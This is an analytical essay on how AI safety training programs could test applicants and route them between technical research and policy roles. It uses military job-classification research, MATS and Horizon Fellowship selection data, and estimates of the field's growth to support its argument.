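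Small differences can still add up in an organization as large as the Army. In simulations based on the same data, using the best equation for each job to assign recruits raised predicted performance by about 0.15 standard deviations over the Army's existing method. By one estimate, this gain was worth $260 million a year, assuming that a standard deviation of performance is worth 40% of salary. Vacancies and recruits' preferences would reduce the gain in practice. The Air Force system that Campbell and Russell describe scored each possible job out of 1,000 points, with 50 for predicted success in technical school and 180 for the recruit's preferences. Most of the rest depended on how urgently the Air Force needed to fill the job and how well its difficulty matched the recruit's aptitude.

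Another problem is that AI safety programs probably test technical skill better than policy skill. Suppose a technical test has a validity of 0.4 and a policy test has a validity of 0.2. Someone who scores 1.5 standard deviations above average on both is predicted to perform 0.6 standard deviations above average in research and 0.3 above in policy, so the program recommends research. Someone who scores 1.5 below average on both is predicted to perform 0.6 below average in research and 0.3 below in policy, so the program recommends policy.

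A program that follows its predictions will therefore tend to send strong applicants into research and weak ones into policy, even if both fields need equally able people. This raises average predicted performance, but only because the program knows so little about who would be good at policy. Over time, this sorting would also give policy work a reputation as the place for people who failed at research. A better test of aptitude for policy work would remedy this.

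### What each path demands and how to test for it

80,000 Hours collects some rough tests that employers have offered for technical work. Google DeepMind's safety team was interested in research engineers who could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic wanted to interview anyone who could, with a few weeks' work, write a complex new feature for a major machine learning library or fix a very serious bug in one. For theoretical research, a good sign is that someone could have got into a top-ten doctoral program in mathematics or theoretical computer science. The Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical work, also looked for ideas about open problems and experience in proving theorems or designing algorithms.

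The engineering tests are less informative now that AI tools can do much of the coding. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. According to MATS's *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, experienced engineers notice when AI-generated code is poorly designed, while junior engineers often accept it uncritically. A program could test this by giving applicants an AI-written experiment with several flaws and asking what they would change.

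Policy work requires a wider mix of skills than technical research. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what the field has published about its hiring needs, lists knowledge of institutions, relationships across the political spectrum, clear writing, a sense of political timing and expertise in a subject such as AI hardware. Few jobs require all of these. MATS's interviewees said that many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist or how Congress differs from the executive branch. They also said that social skills, such as working with opponents and accepting partial wins, separate successful candidates from those who struggle despite strong analytical ability.

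Here are some tasks that would show different parts of each kind of work.

| Part of the work | Test lasting a few hours | Test lasting weeks or months |
|---|---|---|
| Research engineering | Find the flaws in an AI-written experiment | Reproduce a published result |
| Research taste | Choose between two proposed experiments and defend the choice | Propose and run a small project |
| Theory | Find the gap in a proof | Work on an open problem and explain what failed |
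| Policy research | Write a two-page memo recommending one option to a particular official | Draft a comment on a proposed regulation |
| Explaining technical issues | Brief a non-expert for five minutes, then answer questions | Prepare briefings for a legislator's staff |
| Institutions and relationships | Revise a proposal after two offices object for different reasons | Work in a government office as an intern or fellow |

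Someone with government experience should help grade the policy tasks, because a memo that impresses researchers may be too long or too hedged for an official to use. A memo's main purpose is to help the official decide what to do, so the grader could ask what the official would do after reading it and mark it down if the answer is unclear.

Nobody seems to have checked whether tasks such as memos, briefings and role-plays predict performance in AI policy jobs. Memos and briefings sample only part of the work, and even a good role-play can't show whether an agency's staff will return someone's calls after six months. MATS's interviewees thought much of the necessary knowledge was tacit and came only from mentorships and internships in government. They considered taking part in a real policy process far more useful than doing policy projects in isolation. People who can't get a place in a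 national government could work with a local government or a standards body instead.

### How policy fellowships choose people

The Horizon Fellowship gives people a long trial of policy work by paying them to work full-time for one to two years in US executive branch offices, congressional offices and think tanks (Horizon, 2026). Applicants answer written questions, have interviews, provide references and take a short paid work test. Horizon looks for expertise in a technology, which can come from a job, research, policy writing or deep self-study. It doesn't require policy experience, and past fellows include engineers, historians, lawyers and doctors.

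Fellows then choose which offices to approach, and the offices decide whom to take. Horizon reports that nearly all fellows find a host and most receive several offers. Hosts clearly want the people Horizon selects, although they also get a worker whose salary someone else pays. Hosts supervise the work, so they learn how well each fellow performs. Horizon could find out which of its screens work by asking hosts to rate each fellow after six months.

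Horizon also runs the Career Accelerator, a part-time online program from September to May that lets someone with a technical job try policy work without quitting. Applicants first submit a résumé of at most two pages and answers of up to 200 words each, and only some go on to an interview, a paid work test or reference checks.

MATS selects its policy applicants mainly for research skills. It rated them on research skills, analytical communication and soft skills. The research rating predicted whether a stream would rank an applicant with an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.66 for communication and 0.61 for soft skills. No stream ranked any of the 91 applicants with low research ratings. That is reasonable for a research fellowship, but a rejection from MATS's policy tracks is therefore weak evidence of whether someone would make a good congressional staffer.

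### Roles that need both

Technical governance work combines the two fields. Examples include designing safety tests that a regulator could require and working out how to verify that a company is following a rule. MATS scores applicants for this work on both technical and policy relevance. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites unpublished data showing strong demand for people with both kinds of knowledge. *What 3 654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* found that employers often want research skills combined with another skill, such as policy, management or information security.

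If aptitudes for technical and policy work correlate at 0.5, only about 9% of people are in the top fifth for both. But a mixed role doesn't always require excellence in both. Someone who is the third-best engineer and the third-best writer among ten applicants might lose a purely technical or policy role to a specialist and still be the best choice for writing a technical standard. A program that considers only the top applicant in each field will miss this person.

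### Where MATS applicants ended up

MATS gives these figures for each track in the summer 2026 round:

| Track | Applied | Reached mentor review | Ranked by a stream | Offered a place | Offers as a share of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 638 | 147 | 107 | 6.4% |
| Theory | 687 | 229 | 75 | 36 | 5.2% |
| Policy and Strategy | 445 | 201 | 30 | 17 | 3.8% |
| Technical Governance | 373 | 157 | 25 | 20 | 5.4% |
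| Compute Infrastructure | 277 | 69 | 14 | 6 | 2.2% |

Many applicants chose more than one track. The 2,203 applicants made 3,465 choices in total, and 234 people chose both policy tracks. An offer counts in every track the person chose, so some of the 17 people in the Policy and Strategy row may have received their offer from a technical stream. The lower offer rate for policy doesn't show that its applicants were weaker, because the number of offers also depends on how many policy mentors MATS has.

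Technical research also includes more than one role. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* (2026) estimates how much each skill mattered to different groups of mentors, using a separate logistic regression for each group. In the figures below, a value of 1.16 means that being one standard deviation better at that skill multiplied the odds of being ranked by about 3.2, with the other skills held constant.

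| Mentors' subject | Streams | Research skills | Machine learning engineering | Software engineering | Mathematics | Soft skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 1.16 | 0.21 |
| Evaluations of dangerous capabilities | 11 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.14 | −0.11 | −0.43 |
| Control and oversight of AI systems | 13 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.46 |

MATS writes that control and oversight mentors weighted mathematics strongly negatively, but the figure in the table is small and positive. MATS gives no confidence intervals, but with roughly 330 applicants in each regression and fewer than a tenth of them ranked, each figure has a standard error of at least 0.2. Many of the differences could therefore be due to chance, though the large gaps in mathematics and soft skills are probably real.

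Mathematics made up only 7% of the composite score that decided which empirical applicants reached the mentors. A strong mathematician with average engineering skills could therefore have been cut before reaching the interpretability mentors who would most have wanted them. MATS suggests showing mentors a separate score for each subject. Using those scores earlier, when MATS decides which applicants the mentors see, would help more.

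MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* (2026) provides weaker evidence than the regressions do that mentors want different things. Across 25 streams, the correlation between a stream's own ranking and the composite ranged from −0.60 to 0.88. But most of these streams ranked ten people or fewer, and the correlations vary about as much as they would by chance if every stream had the same weak relationship with the composite.

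Applicants' preferences were a fair guide to where they would end up. MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* (2026) covers the 108 people who accepted an offer.

| Applicant's ranking of the stream they joined | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 37% |
| Second or third | 26 | 24% |
| Fourth or lower | 24 | 22% |
| Not on their list | 18 | 17% |

Counting everyone, 61% joined one of their top three streams. MATS's *Part B — 10.0 process & design questions* gives 73%, excluding the 18 people whose stream wasn't on their list, often because they hadn't submitted one. Nearly two-thirds joined a stream other than their recorded first choice, so applicants would be unwise to apply only to their favorite mentor. These figures don't show whether people do better work in a stream they preferred. MATS could check by comparing mentors' ratings of people who joined a preferred stream with ratings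 of those who didn't, though mentors who expect enthusiasm may also rate it generously.

### Where people are most needed

A person who could do either kind of work may want to go where the need is greater. People in the field disagree about where that is, and the evidence is limited, especially for policy.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people work full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work such as governance and advocacy. It puts annual growth at 21% for technical staff and about 30% for non-technical staff, which implies about 130 new technical jobs and 150 new non-technical jobs a year. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026, and guesses that the number finishing policy fellowships is in the mid-hundreds. On these figures, there would be 16 to 20 research fellows for each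 new technical job, but only about three policy fellows for each new non-technical job.

The true ratios must be much lower. A single MATS cohort has about 120 fellows, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites a MATS figure that 80% of participants from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. At that rate, one cohort would fill most of the 130 technical jobs. The analysis counted staff from team pages, LinkedIn and published work, and one commenter suggests it missed a third to a half of them. It also leaves out congressional staff. Jobs also open up when people leave, not only when new ones are created, and some fellows complete several fellowships. Still, these errors would have to be much larger on the technical side to reverse the comparison, so junior researchers probably face more competition for each job.

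Employers' accounts suggest that seniority matters more than field. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that technical, policy and communications organizations all struggled to find people who could lead work independently. MATS's interviewees said technical teams lack senior people to supervise juniors, so they hire only those who need little supervision. The interviewees expected demand for junior people who mainly execute technical work to fall within two to five years as AI takes over more of that work. They also saw growing demand for people who manage projects or turn technical work into policy. But most of these interviews were about technical work, and a forecast by 23 people about such a fast-changing field could easily be wrong.

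In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), the leaders of 38 organizations named useful programs for people who want to enter the field. They mentioned BlueDot's courses most often, followed by the Talos Fellowship, which prepares people for AI policy work in Europe, and then MATS. This mildly suggests that policy training is in demand, although the number of leaders who named each program may differ by only a few.

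Policy jobs also have restrictions that technical jobs often lack. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that many require people to live in Washington or Brussels, and some require citizenship, a security clearance or a particular degree. The demand for policy staff in Washington therefore hardly matters for an engineer in India who has no plans to move.

If one field needs people more, a program can send more people there and still use its predictions to choose them. *A simple proof of a personnel classification theorem* (Brogden, 1954) shows that the best way to assign people is to add a constant for each job to everyone's predicted performance in it, then send each person to the job with the highest total. Suppose a program's predictions for research and policy each have a validity of 0.4 and correlate at 0.5 with each other. Adding 0.2 standard deviations to everyone's policy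 prediction would send 69% of people to policy instead of 50%. The average gain in performance would fall only from 0.16 to 0.14 standard deviations, because the people who switched were predicted to do nearly as well in policy as in research.

### Whether to start with technical work

A common suggestion for people unsure which path to take is to start with technical research. 80,000 Hours notes that they may be able to move into governance later, because governance work often benefits from technical training and industry experience, which most people lack. Horizon is willing to take engineers without policy experience, which shows that the move is possible. Technical work also gives faster feedback, so people can find out sooner whether they are good at it.

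The advice depends on the move from policy into research being harder than the reverse, which is probably true for research engineering. But starting with technical work has drawbacks. Someone who spends three years learning to run experiments has less time to learn how a bill becomes law and to build the contacts and tacit knowledge that matter in government. If MATS's interviewees are right, entry-level technical jobs will also become scarcer. People may also stop considering policy once they have spent years on research. At Berea College, few students who hadn't planned to study science switched into it, and people with an untested talent for policy may be just as unlikely to discover it.

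Starting with technical work makes sense for someone with a quantitative background, no clear preference and a few months to spare, but less so for a lawyer, a former legislative aide or a scientist whose colleagues always ask them to speak to the press. A program that told everyone to start with research would also lose all the benefit of routing people.

### A routing procedure

A program can begin by having everyone who might suit either technical research or policy work try both. Two three-hour sessions would be enough for a first look. Participants could critique and fix an experiment in one session, and write a memo and brief a non-expert about it in the other. They shouldn't have to name a preferred field beforehand, since many will know one field only by reputation.

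The program should compare a person's score on each task with the scores of people entering that field, because scores on a research task and a policy task can't be compared directly. A philosophy graduate may write better than everyone else at an engineering bootcamp and still be an average writer among policy applicants. To get a comparison group, the program could pay some recent applicants to each field to do the tasks, or share anonymous scores with another program.

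The program then has to allow for how well each test predicts performance. Suppose someone scores 1.0 standard deviation above the average technical applicant on a test with a validity of 0.4, and 1.2 above the average policy applicant on a test with a validity of 0.2. Multiplying each score by its validity predicts performance 0.40 standard deviations above average in research and 0.24 in policy, so research looks better despite the lower score. But the policy prediction is less certain, so the program should look for better evidence before steering this person away from policy.

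People whose predictions for the two fields are far apart can choose early. For the others, the program should delay the choice and let them do more work in both. The formula for valuing another month of a trial also applies here, with the gap between the two roles replacing the distance from the hiring bar. Some of the organizations MATS interviewed suggested four-week work trials. A twelve-week program could offer one in each field and leave the last four weeks for the field the participant chooses. The program will learn far more from four weeks of work than from three hours, though not whether someone can lead a research project or earn an agency's trust. If the predictions are still close at the end, the participant loses little by choosing the field whose tasks they would rather do again, or the one where they can legally work.

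Each supervisor should rate the participant against other newcomers to that field and describe specific strengths. A general rating of quality won't help with routing, and even the four separate ratings that MATS's mentors gave mostly rose and fell together. The program should also record which role it recommended, which one the person took and how they were doing two years later. It can't tell whether its advice was good unless it also tracks the people who ignored it.

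Programs should also send results to the applicants they reject. A program could tell someone that they scored near the bottom of technical applicants but in the top quarter of policy applicants, and give them the deadline for the next policy fellowship. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests listing similar programs in rejection emails and letting applicants who came close skip the first stage of other programs' selection. It also suggests that programs share a database of promising applicants who agree to be listed. The database should record what each applicant was good at as well as how close they came, because someone who was too weak an engineer for one program may be a good policy fellow for another that is struggling to find one.
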